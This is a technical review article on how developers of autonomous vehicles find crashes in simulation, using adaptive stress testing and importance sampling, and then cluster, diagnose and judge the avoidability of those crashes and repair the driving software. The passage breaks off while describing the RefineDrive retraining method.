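# Acting on failures found in simulation: safety mechanisms in autonomous vehicles

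## From a simulated crash to a change in the vehicle

Autonomous vehicles drive themselves for some or all of a trip. Developers test them on roads, but road tests come late in development and put people at risk, so they do much of their search for dangerous behaviour in simulation. Many simulated tests are designed to cause a crash. An algorithm repeatedly varies, for example, a pedestrian's movements or the errors in the vehicle's sensors until the vehicle crashes.

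How much a developer must understand about a simulated crash before acting on it depends on the kind of change it plans to make, and engineers disagree about which kind is best. *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (Stanford HAI, 2022) says that designers can address a failure in the vehicle's built-in safety mechanisms only once they know when and why it happened. That is probably too strong, because a company that knows its vehicles crash in heavy rain can keep them out of heavy rain without knowing which part of the software the rain affects. But this doesn't fix the software, and it may take vehicles that were never in danger off the road.

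### The vehicle and its vocabulary

Most of the field's terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. SAE defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, as quoted in ACT Research's *What is automated driving system*. Cruise control that needs a driver to watch the road is therefore not an ADS.

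*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) lists the four modules that an autonomous driving system usually contains. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a set of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The driving policy decides what the vehicle does next, given what it perceives. In some systems, a single neural network replaces most of these modules. Errors pass from one module to the next. If perception places a cyclist a metre too far to the left, the planner can make a decision that would be sensible if the cyclist were there, and the fault will look like bad planning.

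A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated safety requirement, such as a collision or entry into a closed lane. The requirement normally covers both the vehicle and its surroundings. For example, whether a vehicle meets the requirement "do not hit pedestrians" depends on what the pedestrians do, so the vehicle can fail even when every part of it works as specified. A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause and that the same change would fix. A hundred simulated collisions with people stepping off a kerb may all belong to one failure mode. A disturbance is anything a simulation varies to provoke a failure, such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other road users.

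The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. A fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as braking in lane, that takes over when the normal driving policy is judged unsafe. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue its trip. Drafters of new United Nations rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead, according to the guidance document in *ADS* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' archive of the negotiations.

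"Safety mechanism" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, the term covers only measures against faults, such as a second processor that checks the first, or a circuit that detects a dead sensor and switches to a spare. Stanford HAI uses the term more broadly, for any built-in feature that prevents a failure or limits its harm. The broad meaning suits simulated crashes better, because in many of them nothing has broken and a fault detector would find nothing.

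### Three levels of search

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference on the search for failures. A black-box search algorithm feeds inputs to the vehicle's software and observes the results without using any knowledge of the software's internals. White-box methods, which analyze the internals mathematically, can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but they scale poorly to systems as large as a modern ADS.

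Write x for a whole sequence of disturbances, one per time step, and p(x) for how probable that sequence is in the real environment. Engineers supply p from expert judgement or fit it to data. Corso and colleagues then distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x that makes the vehicle violate its safety requirement.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all the x that cause a violation, find the one with the highest p(x).
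- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance that a run with disturbances drawn from p ends in a violation.

Falsification suits aviation, where a single credible counterexample is a serious matter. It is less well suited to cars. Corso told Stanford HAI that in a city one can always find some pathological situation that ends in a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from which a developer would learn very little: an oncoming car swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment and leaves it no way to avoid a collision.

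Estimating the probability of failure is the most informative task and usually takes the most computation. Random simulation needs roughly three million crash-free runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws disturbances from a different distribution q, chosen to make crashes common. It then weights each crash by p(x)/q(x) so that the average still estimates the true rate. If q is badly chosen, a few crashes with very large weights dominate the average and make the estimate unreliable.

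Most software available in 2020 performed only the first task, falsification. Corso and colleagues listed nine academic and commercial tools, all of which did this. The AST Toolbox also looked for the most likely failure, and the TrustworthySearch API also estimated probabilities. The survey compared the tools' features but did not test them against one another.

### Adaptive stress testing at a crosswalk

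Adaptive stress testing (AST) addresses the middle task. Lee and colleagues developed it for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and framed the search as a Markov decision process. In such a process, an agent observes a state at each time step, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. In AST, the agent controls the vehicle's surroundings rather than the vehicle, and its actions are the disturbances. Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, then finds the disturbances that earn the largest total reward.

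The reward determines what the search finds. In the version by Lee and colleagues it has three cases, where s is the state of the simulation and x now stands for the disturbance at a single step:

- If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, the agent receives −d, where d is the miss distance, meaning how close the run came to a failure.
- At every other step, the agent receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of how probable that disturbance was in that state.

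The miss distance matters early on, before the agent has caused any crash, because it shows which attempts came closer to one. The product of the step probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence, so adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of that probability. If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the agent earns the most reward by first causing a crash and then making that crash as probable as it can.

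*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) moved the method from aircraft to cars, using a deliberately simple scene. One car approached a pedestrian crossing on a two-lane neighbourhood road at 25 miles per hour, with no other traffic. At each step, the search set six numbers for each pedestrian: two components each for acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of position, and the error in its measurement of velocity. A pedestrian's most probable behaviour was to keep walking in a straight line. For the driving policy, the researchers adapted a common formula for following the car ahead so that it treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as that car. The policy ignored anyone still on the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe but kept it to see whether the search would exploit it.

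A pedestrian who started four metres from the centre of the car's lane hardly had to do anything unusual to be hit. The search paid a total penalty of only 1.7 for unlikely disturbances, compared with 62 when the pedestrian started two metres away. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the car as starting 35 metres from the crossing, which it would reach in about 3.1 seconds at its initial speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers four metres in 2.9 seconds, so the two meet if both carry on, and little time is left once the pedestrian has stepped into the road and the driving policy has reacted. A pedestrian who starts two metres away reaches the middle of the lane in 1.4 seconds, long before the car, and has to turn towards it to be hit.

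Who is at fault in a simulated crash determines whether a designer can use it. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blamed the car for the four-metre collision and proposed extending what it senses and responds to beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian for the two-metre collision, and for another in a scene with two pedestrians, and proposed no design change for either. The search returns any event that meets the definition of failure it was given, regardless of blame. The researchers suggested counting only collisions for which the vehicle is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility on the road.

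A car-following formula at an empty crossing is easy to make fail, and for years it was unclear whether these searches would also find failures in commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested AST on a commercial self-driving truck planner in simulated highway scenes where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. Two thousand runs with random sensor noise produced no collisions, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 670 under the same noise. When a trained AST agent chose the noise, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision. This percentage measures how good the agent was at causing crashes and cannot be used to estimate how often the truck would crash in service.

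The same experiment exposed a weakness in AST. A second method, which trains a generative model to produce many different failures, caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs, but those collisions were far more probable. Their average log-probability, summed up to impact, was about −1,491, against −2,870 for AST. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, but its agent had settled on one pattern that caused collisions and kept repeating it. AST therefore returns the most likely failure its search reached, which may not be the most likely one overall.

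### Which crash to fix first

A simpler case than the truck is a sensor that misjudges a pedestrian's position at every time step. The errors are independent, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood of an error of z standard deviations is −z²/2 plus a constant. When two runs have the same length, the constants cancel, so we can compare the runs by their sums of squared errors. The constants don't cancel if the runs differ in length, and comparing the raw totals would then be misleading.

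Suppose the search finds two crashes. The first needs a single error of 4σ, with no error at any other step, and scores −4²/2 = −8. The second needs three errors of 2σ and scores 3 × (−2²/2) = −6. The difference is 2, and e² is about 7.4, so the sequence with three moderate errors is about 7.4 times as likely as the sequence with one extreme error. The extreme error lowers the score more because the score depends on the square of each error. If both crashes were equally severe and cost the same to prevent, an engineer would start with the second.

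This ranking is easy to upset. The two crosswalk papers did not use log-probability in the reward. They penalised the distance of each disturbance from its average value, as a stand-in for probability, and on that scale the order reverses. It can also reverse when one asks about a whole failure mode instead of a single sequence:

| Measure | One 4σ error | Three 2σ errors | More likely, on this measure |
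| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood of the exact sequence | −8 | −6 | Three errors |
| Distance-based reward used by Koren and colleagues in 2019 | −1.6 | −3.3 | One error |
| Chance of errors at least this large, same direction, at the given steps | 3.2 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 | One error |

The last row applies if each of the three errors must reach 2σ to cause the crash. If they only need to add up to 6σ, so that a large error at one step can make up for a small one at another, the chance rises to about 27 in 100,000 and the three-error mode ranks first again. Most-likely-failure analysis ranks individual sequences. Ranking failure modes is harder because it requires estimating the total probability of all the sequences in each mode.

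Likelihood is still a better guide than the mere possibility of a crash. Some crash can nearly always be forced, so the list of possible crashes is endless, and engineers need a reason to work on one before another. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that no other single failure sequence can be more probable than the most likely one, though this bound is useful only if the search really found the most likely failure, which the truck experiment gives reason to doubt. Engineers also have to consider severity, since a frequent scrape may matter less than a rare collision at motorway speed, and whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash. Warner and colleagues checked nine of the truck collisions against the truck's braking limits and found that four were physically unavoidable. All of these rankings inherit the errors of p, the model of what the real world is likely to do, which is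 one reason to ask how far a simulated failure justifies changing the vehicle.

### From the crash to the change

An overview of these methods from the Stanford AI Lab describes a design cycle in which engineers use failures found in testing to understand a system's flaws and fix them in the next iteration. In more detail, the loop has six steps: find, diagnose, respond, retest, release and watch. In the crosswalk example, the search finds the collision. Diagnosis, which may involve replaying one crash or comparing hundreds statistically, traces the collision to a policy that ignores people on the kerb. The response might be to widen the area the policy takes into account.

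Retesting has to do more than replay the old crash. A car that now reacts to everyone near the kerb may brake for people waiting at a bus stop, and the driver behind may not expect it. A failure that a software change introduces or brings back is called a regression. Lee and colleagues built a variant of AST to look for regressions. It runs two versions of a system side by side and searches for the most likely sequence of events in which the version under test fails and the baseline does not. After release, developers watch the vehicles on real roads, where pedestrians do not always walk in straight lines as the simulated ones do.

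Regulators have begun to write parts of this loop into law. UN News (2026) reports that rules agreed at the United Nations in June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria and to monitor performance continuously after deployment. The rules rely more on this monitoring and the manufacturer's documented safety argument than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. One of the two instruments, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the contracting countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

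Engineers disagree about the middle step, the response. After seeing the crosswalk collision, some would correct the driving policy so that it slows for a person about to step off the kerb. Others, who doubt that anyone can find and correct every such flaw, would add a runtime monitor, an independent component that watches the ADS as it drives and triggers a fallback when a collision is close. A more cautious developer would narrow the ODD to exclude such crossings until the vehicle can handle them, and make sure that it stops safely if it leaves the ODD. Some safety engineers would want to know how a policy with this flaw got through requirements, review and testing, and would change that process as well as the code.

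## Finding out when and why the system failed

A good search for failures gives the developer too many of them. The agent that attacked the commercial truck planner caused a collision in nearly every run, and at that rate it can produce more than a thousand crash recordings a day, many of which show the same problem. Someone has to sort the recordings, find when each run went wrong, trace the failure to a component and decide whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash.

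### What the truck experiment measured

Warner and colleagues ran the experiment with engineers from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They disturbed a single quantity, the position at which the truck perceived the nearest other vehicle. At each time step they added a Gaussian error with mean zero, and its standard deviation in metres grew with distance:

σx = 0.02x + 1 along the road, and σy = 0.00625y + 0.2 across it.

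For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the formulas give a typical error of 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres across it. The formulas are a specification, an upper bound on how inaccurate the truck's perception may be, rather than a description of a real sensor. The researchers chose this approach because real sensor errors are skewed and expensive to measure. A collision in this experiment is evidence about which errors the planner cannot tolerate, but the truck's own sensors may not make those errors.

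The researchers compared three ways of choosing the errors. Monte Carlo simulation draws them at random, and AST trains an agent to pick them. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) starts from 500 random error sequences and keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. It then uses those sequences to train a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data. The model generates another 500 sequences, and the cycle repeats with these more dangerous sequences.

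| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Cloud computing cost per collision | Root-mean-square closing speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | 12.8 m/s |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | 10.7 m/s |

AST needs less than a twentieth of the computation DiFS does to find a crash, but the crashes DiFS finds are more probable. Random noise alone made the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula used in the crosswalk tests, crash in 40.1% of runs. Warner and colleagues also report collisions during merges, but all their figures come from the cut-in.

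### Grouping crashes into failure modes

To look for failure modes, Warner and colleagues took 300 collisions caused by the AST agent and represented each as a list of the errors at every time step. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns over time that account for most of the differences between these lists. Let D be a table with one collision per row and the average sequence μ subtracted from each row, and let the columns of V hold the k strongest patterns. Then D\* = DV describes each collision by only k scores. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorted the collisions into three groups by these scores.

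Reversing the calculation, by multiplying a group's typical scores by the transpose of V and adding μ, gives a typical error sequence for that group, which the researchers call an "eigenfailure". When they fed these sequences back to the truck, it crashed in every scenario they tried. The trained agent also caused collisions in new scenes, in all 100 runs with the cut-in 5 metres nearer and all 100 with it 5 metres farther away.

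Errors along the road varied widely between collisions, while errors across the road followed much the same pattern each time. Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road have the larger effect on a cut-in. For a perception team, that would mean improving distance accuracy first.

The conclusion may be right, but PCA doesn't establish it. The analysis looked only at collisions and subtracted their average, which removes any error common to all of them, even if every collision depended on it. The noise specification also gave errors along the road roughly nine times the spread in the example above, so they had more room to vary. A more direct test would be to switch off the noise in one direction at a time and count the remaining collisions.

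The three groups come from an agent that had settled on one pattern, so they may be variations on a single failure mode. The first three components explain only 40% of the variance. The patterns also include an artefact of the search. The agent pushed the perceived position rightward before the collision, although only a leftward error was needed to cause it. An engineer who took the whole sequence as the cause would be partly investigating behaviour produced by the test software.

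*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) groups crashes by what the vehicles did. The method turns each simulated crash into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in", "the other car brakes in the same lane" and "collision". The distance between two sequences is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, so two sequences that differ by one idle time step have a distance of 1. The method links each crash to its nearest neighbours, weights each link by 1/(1 + distance), and looks for densely connected clusters in the resulting network.

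For each of two simulated driving policies, clustering reduced about 200 distinct failures to about 12 groups. The researchers watched recordings from the groups and recognised the problems in them, such as a car that changes lane into a vehicle beside it or doesn't brake when the car ahead slows down. The setting was simple, with two vehicles in a two-dimensional highway simulator. The researchers tuned the clustering to match about 100 crashes they had sorted by hand.

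Event sequences are much easier to read than noise patterns, but both describe symptoms. Two rear-end collisions with identical events can belong to different failure modes if, for example, late detection caused one and weak braking caused the other. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) tests a suspected cause by varying the conditions of a failed scenario while trying to preserve that cause. It runs the variants and uses their execution traces to sort the results into no failure, a different failure, or a failure with the same root cause. If most variants either don't fail or fail differently, the suspected cause was probably wrong or too narrow.

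Little public data from real roads is available for testing these methods. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses in human-driven cars because no public logs of autonomous vehicle failures existed.

### Finding the decisive moment

The most useful part of a crash recording is usually the time before impact. In the truck data, the time steps with the most weight in the principal components came just before the collision, and Warner and colleagues suggest concentrating repairs there. Their other measurements point to a slightly earlier moment. In the DiFS runs, the time to collision (how long until impact if nothing changes) fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before the crash. The braking needed to avoid the crash exceeded the truck's limit of 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before it, so for about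 two seconds the danger was measurable and braking could still have helped.

Those averages come from nine collisions or fewer. The test was also giving the truck a false position for the other vehicle during those two seconds, so a runtime monitor that relied on the same perception could have missed the danger too.

A longer or busier scene has to be trimmed before an engineer can find the decisive moment. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) calls this step simplification and defines it as finding the smallest part of a scenario that still produces the failure. An engineer can remove one vehicle, rerun the scene, and leave that vehicle out if the crash still happens. Repeating this leaves only the road users needed to produce the crash. Some tools also narrow the time span by saving the software's internal state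 around the failure, so that a developer can step through those few cycles and ignore the minutes before them.

All of this assumes that the same scenario gives the same result every time, which is not always true. Shaw and colleagues point out that the order and timing of messages, and how the operating system schedules work, can change what the ADS does. If a crash disappears when a cyclist is removed, that may be due to chance, so the original scene also needs to be rerun several times.

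### Locating the responsible component

The most basic method is to replay the recording and look at each module's output. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this for failures on a test track, not in simulation, with a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In one crash, perception had missed the pedestrian for at least a second. In another case, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it, so it judged that moving forward was safe. The most common fault was in planning, where the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

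If the failure can be rerun in simulation, an engineer can replace one module's output with the true values. If the car still hits the pedestrian when given the pedestrian's exact position, there is a fault somewhere after perception. If perfect perception prevents the crash, the result is harder to interpret, because perception may have been unusually bad or the planner may be too sensitive to ordinary errors. This ambiguity is inherent in the truck experiment, and engineers can settle who has to fix what only if a requirement states how much error the planner must tolerate.

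Rerunning a crash many times is slow, and newer tools try to avoid it. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, which uses language models to trace a failure from a single recording to the code. HINT first reconstructs the scene from above and lists the modules that could have caused the failure. It checks whether each module's output makes sense given the inputs, the map and what happened next, to separate the module that started the problem from those that passed it on. It then lists the tasks that module performed in the failed run. It works out what each task should do from the design documents and, separately, what each task does from the code, then ranks the tasks with the largest mismatch first.

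One of the test cases was an Apollo bug from 2017. A car with plenty of room failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle, which from the outside just looked like overcaution. Its prediction module had wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in one condition in the module's more than 29,000 lines of code. A filter meant to stop the module from predicting lane changes by vehicles close to the car also deleted the forecasts in which those vehicles stayed in their lane, so the module selected a wrong forecast from those that remained.

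Zheng and colleagues reproduced nine real Apollo bugs in simulation. HINT identified the right module for eight of them and listed the faulty class, a unit of code containing related functions, among its first five suggestions for seven. Given the same recording, documents and code, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code did so for five. On 63 faults the researchers planted, the figures were 66.7% for HINT and 28.6% for Claude Code. The tests included no perception faults and no failures that appeared more than five seconds after their cause. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible, and it doesn't apply to systems in which a single neural network does most of the driving.

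Finding the faulty code is easier than explaining the failure. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested a system of language-model agents on 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless haul trucks. Volvo's team receives incidents from simulation, test tracks and customer sites, and the paper does not separate its results by source. The system's top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fix then judged whether any of the three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in nine cases, the other in four. In three cases, the system pointed to the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of the defect.

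In one of these incidents, a truck under a reduced speed limit sometimes drove onto the edge of a ramp that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. The software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, and the search switched off when the truck briefly exceeded the limit. The person who reported the incident had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. An agent working alone accepted that theory and missed the defect. Better speed control might have made the symptom rarer, but the search would still have switched off whenever the truck went slightly too fast.

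Few papers study this stage, although hundreds describe how to make simulated cars crash. Shaw and colleagues searched for work on debugging automated driving published between 2015 and February 2025. They got 6,641 results, screened the 2,000 most relevant and found 15 papers that qualified, only three of which dealt with repair. This count is a little low because it excludes papers presented mainly as testing and predates HINT, the Volvo system and the truck analysis, but there are still very few papers on what to do after finding a failure.

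### Asking whether the crash was avoidable

Some crashes don't call for a repair to the system, because no driver could have prevented them. The quickest way to identify them is to calculate the braking required. A vehicle closing on an obstacle at speed v, with a gap d, must decelerate at v²/2d or more to avoid hitting it. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a truck that can brake at 7 m/s² needs about 7 metres. Warner and colleagues used this check to rule out four of the truck collisions as unavoidable. But a truck that brakes too late also reaches a point where it cannot stop in time, so some of the four may have been avoidable a second earlier.

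In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewound each simulated collision by two seconds, a figure based on human reaction times, and reran the scene with the car controlled differently. The other cars reacted to the changes instead of repeating their recorded movements. The researchers first tried up to 100 new settings for the planner's three adjustable parameters. If none prevented the crash, they replaced the planner with a separate policy that had learned to choose whichever action seemed least likely to end in a collision.

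They ran 15,000 simulated tests in each of two junction scenes. With the most varied traffic, the results were:

| Scene | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the cautious policy | Not avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oncoming car turns across the vehicle's path | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The columns suggest different remedies. If new settings prevent a crash, the planner may need only retuning, but if only the cautious policy prevents it, that suggests the planner's design is too limited. In one crash of the first kind, the car ahead stopped suddenly while turning. The tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner responded only to vehicles within a certain angle and the stopped car was outside it. A wider angle should have prevented the crash but might also make the car react to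 vehicles that pose no danger, so the researchers leave the trade-off to the developer.

A crash that neither of the two drivers tried could avoid was not necessarily unavoidable, since a better driver might have escaped it. The two-second rewind was just long enough for the tested car to stop completely, because its top speed was only 2 metres per second and it could brake at 1 m/s². A truck travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 7 m/s² needs more than three and a half seconds to stop. If testers applied the same two-second rule to motorway driving, they would excuse many crashes that an attentive driver would have seen coming.

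In later work, *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), the share of collisions that were avoidable varied with the controller driving the car. Using the same crash-generation method and test setup, it was about 40% with one controller and 84% with another. The paper uses avoidability as a rough proxy for how useful a crash is to engineers, but does not measure whether avoidable crashes help them debug.

Humeniuk and colleagues instead judge the other road user, discarding a crash if the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, their formula gives a safe distance of 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 10 metres, where 0.2 seconds is the automated car's assumed reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 30 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 20 metres therefore counts as the automated car's failure if the assumed reaction time is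 0.2 seconds, but as the other driver's if it is one second.

The simulator can also cause failures. In *AETHER* (2026), a testbed built from reconstructed scenes, some tests replayed the recorded movements of other vehicles, which could not react to the tested car. In these replays, the tested car was not at fault in 200 collisions with other vehicles, 98% of which were rear-end collisions. Once the other traffic could react, such collisions fell by 0.28 per run, while the rate of at-fault collisions did not clearly change. A team that diagnosed every crash in the replays would have spent much of its time on collisions that were not the tested car's fault.

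### Testing components separately

Unlike the methods so far, which all start from a crash of the whole vehicle, compositional validation starts from the parts. Anthony Corso described it to Stanford HAI as testing components such as the vision system separately to learn how each one fails, then using that knowledge to judge the safety of the whole vehicle. He called it the most exciting direction in the field and said it needed much more work.

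*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives an early argument for separating sensing from planning. Developers can test sensing offline by comparing its output with large sets of recorded and labelled scenes, but they can't test planning that way because other road users respond to what the car does. To handle sensing errors, the paper proposes at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object, which also makes each subsystem easier to validate.

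Whether the failures are independent makes a large difference. Suppose two sensors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object once in a million. But suppose every miss happens in fog, which is present 1% of the time. Each sensor then misses one object in ten in fog. If the misses are otherwise unrelated, both miss the same object in 1% of foggy cases, or once in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times as often, even though testing each sensor separately would show the same miss rate as before.

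One remedy is to measure each component separately in each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The researchers split the image data into bright and dark sets and built a statistical model of the network's errors for each. They then combined each model with the rest of the control loop over 20 time steps, and also examined what happens when the light changes partway through. An engineer can use this analysis to tell whether the danger comes from darkness or from the change in light, without simulating a camera image for every step.

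The truck's noise specification could serve the same purpose. The perception team would show that the sensors stay within it, and the planning team would show that the planner handles any errors within it. But it currently limits only the spread of the errors at each moment, not how long they last. A sensor that places a car 2 metres too far away for a full second could meet the limit at every step, even though the noise model would almost never generate such a run of errors.

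### What each diagnosis points to

A diagnosis narrows the choice of response but rarely leaves only one. If the perception system misses pedestrians at dusk, a developer can retrain it, add a sensor that doesn't depend on daylight, or keep the vehicle from driving at dusk until one of those fixes is ready. A wrong priority between rules is usually easier to correct. Shaw and colleagues describe systems in which separate algorithms for tasks such as lane keeping and pedestrian avoidance follow a fixed order of priority, and a poor order lets the wrong algorithm take precedence. Any of these diagnoses may also reveal a missing requirement or test, in which case the engineering process needs to change too.

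| Diagnosis | Typical evidence | Responses it points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detection | The object is in the sensor data but not in perception's output | Retrain perception; add an independent sensor; drive more slowly, or not at all, where detection is poor |
| Wrong prediction | Perception tracks the object correctly, but the forecast differs from what it does | Correct the prediction module; plan for several possible forecasts; add a monitor that checks the gap without using the forecast |
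| Wrong priority between rules | The inputs are correct, but a less important rule overrides a safety rule | Reorder the rules and retest for regressions; add a monitor that enforces the safety rule |
| Condition outside the ODD | The failure appears only in weather, at speeds or on roads that the approval does not cover | Detect the exit from the ODD and reach a minimal risk condition; avoid routes that lead there; extend the ODD only after further development and testing |

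## The case for correcting the driving software

When a search in simulation shows that a driving policy hits pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, the most direct response is to correct the policy. Engineers who favour this response treat each failure as a sign of where the policy is weak. They argue mainly that a policy that drives well rarely needs a separate safety mechanism to intervene.

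Suppose a policy gets into a dangerous situation once every 1,000 miles, and a runtime monitor prevents the crash 95% of the time. The vehicle then crashes once every 20,000 miles and makes an emergency manoeuvre almost once every 1,000. Improving the monitor to prevent 97.5% of the crashes would halve the crash rate but leave about as many emergency manoeuvres, each of which can surprise the driver behind. Correcting the policy so that it gets into half as many dangerous situations would halve both the crashes and the emergency manoeuvres. This assumes the monitor works equally well in the situations that remain, which may be wrong if the correction mainly removes the easy ones.

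Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a loop of this kind in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A set of models called the Critic goes through driving logs, flags problematic scenarios and produces feedback for improving the driving software. In a later post, Waymo (2026) says that the Critic looks for bad driving both in simulation and on the road.

How developers correct a driving policy depends on how it works. An engineer can read and change the rules and settings of a conventional planner. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to something as definite as a following distance, so developers usually have to retrain the network.

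### Changing the planner's rules

In the junction tests by Nishiyama and colleagues, changing only the planner settings prevented almost half of the collisions. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find such changes for Apollo.

FixDrive starts from a recording in which Apollo broke a rule, such as a traffic law, that engineers have written as a formula. It calculates the robustness at each time step, which measures how far Apollo was from breaking the rule. Under a speed limit of 60 km/h, a car doing 50 has a robustness of 10, and a robustness of zero or less counts as a violation. FixDrive finds the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss, when robustness first fell to a chosen threshold. It sends pictures of both moments to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that can process images, along with the rule, the weather and Apollo's current settings.

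The model returns a short program in µDrive, a language for describing driving behaviour. One example in the paper sets the cruising speed to 30 km/h at a junction when the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres. An engineer can read a rule like this and reject it if it looks wrong, which is much harder with the weights of a retrained network.

The researchers tried this on eight simulated scenarios in which Apollo usually or always failed. Apollo had a collision in two, broke Chinese traffic law in five, and got stuck behind a stationary vehicle in one. For each scenario, the researchers generated 20 repairs and reran the scene with each one. The share of repairs that worked ranged from 15% to 100% and averaged 51%. Each query cost about $0.08, and the whole analysis of a recording took less than 15 minutes. In the hardest scenario, a developer would need six or seven attempts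 on average to get a working repair. The queries would cost only about $0.50, though testing each attempt in simulation would take more time.

The success rate on new failures could be lower, because the researchers chose the near-miss threshold using the same eight scenarios. They tried seven thresholds, and only the one they chose led to a working repair in all eight.

To look for side effects, the researchers applied their 22 repairs in 269 of Apollo's official test scenarios, which cover ordinary city driving. Apollo finished 253 of them, including all 244 it had finished before. Accidents fell from nine to eight, and they attribute the remaining eight to other road users. The repairs evidently did little harm in ordinary traffic, but there were too few accidents to begin with for the test to show whether the repairs prevent many crashes.

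It is debatable whether FixDrive corrects a failure at its source. In one scenario, Apollo turned right into the path of a car going straight on, because it had predicted the car would not be in its way. The repair made Apollo keep larger gaps whenever a vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. This prevented the collision, but the prediction module can still make the same mistake. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues do show that FixDrive has an advantage over runtime enforcement, which alters the planned path while the car is driving. They regard enforcement as a last resort. The enforcement tool they tested could not reverse Apollo's decision not to yield, and Apollo crashed in every run.

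### Retraining a network on its own failures

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) corrects a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. The model has four billion weights and had already learned to drive by imitating people. It plans the next four seconds of driving as eight points, using the front camera image, the car's current state and its recent path. RefineDrive retrains the model in four stages.

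The first stage is failure discovery. The model plans a path for each scene in its training data, and a simulator carries out the plan. The failures form the set

D = {(q, τ) : NC(τ) = 0 or DAC(τ) = 0},

where q is the driving context and τ is the planned path. NC stands for "no at-fault collisions" and DAC for "drivable area compliance". A plan therefore enters the set if it causes a collision for which the car is at fault or takes the car off the drivable area. Harsh braking doesn't count, and neither does a collision that the simulator attributes to another road user.

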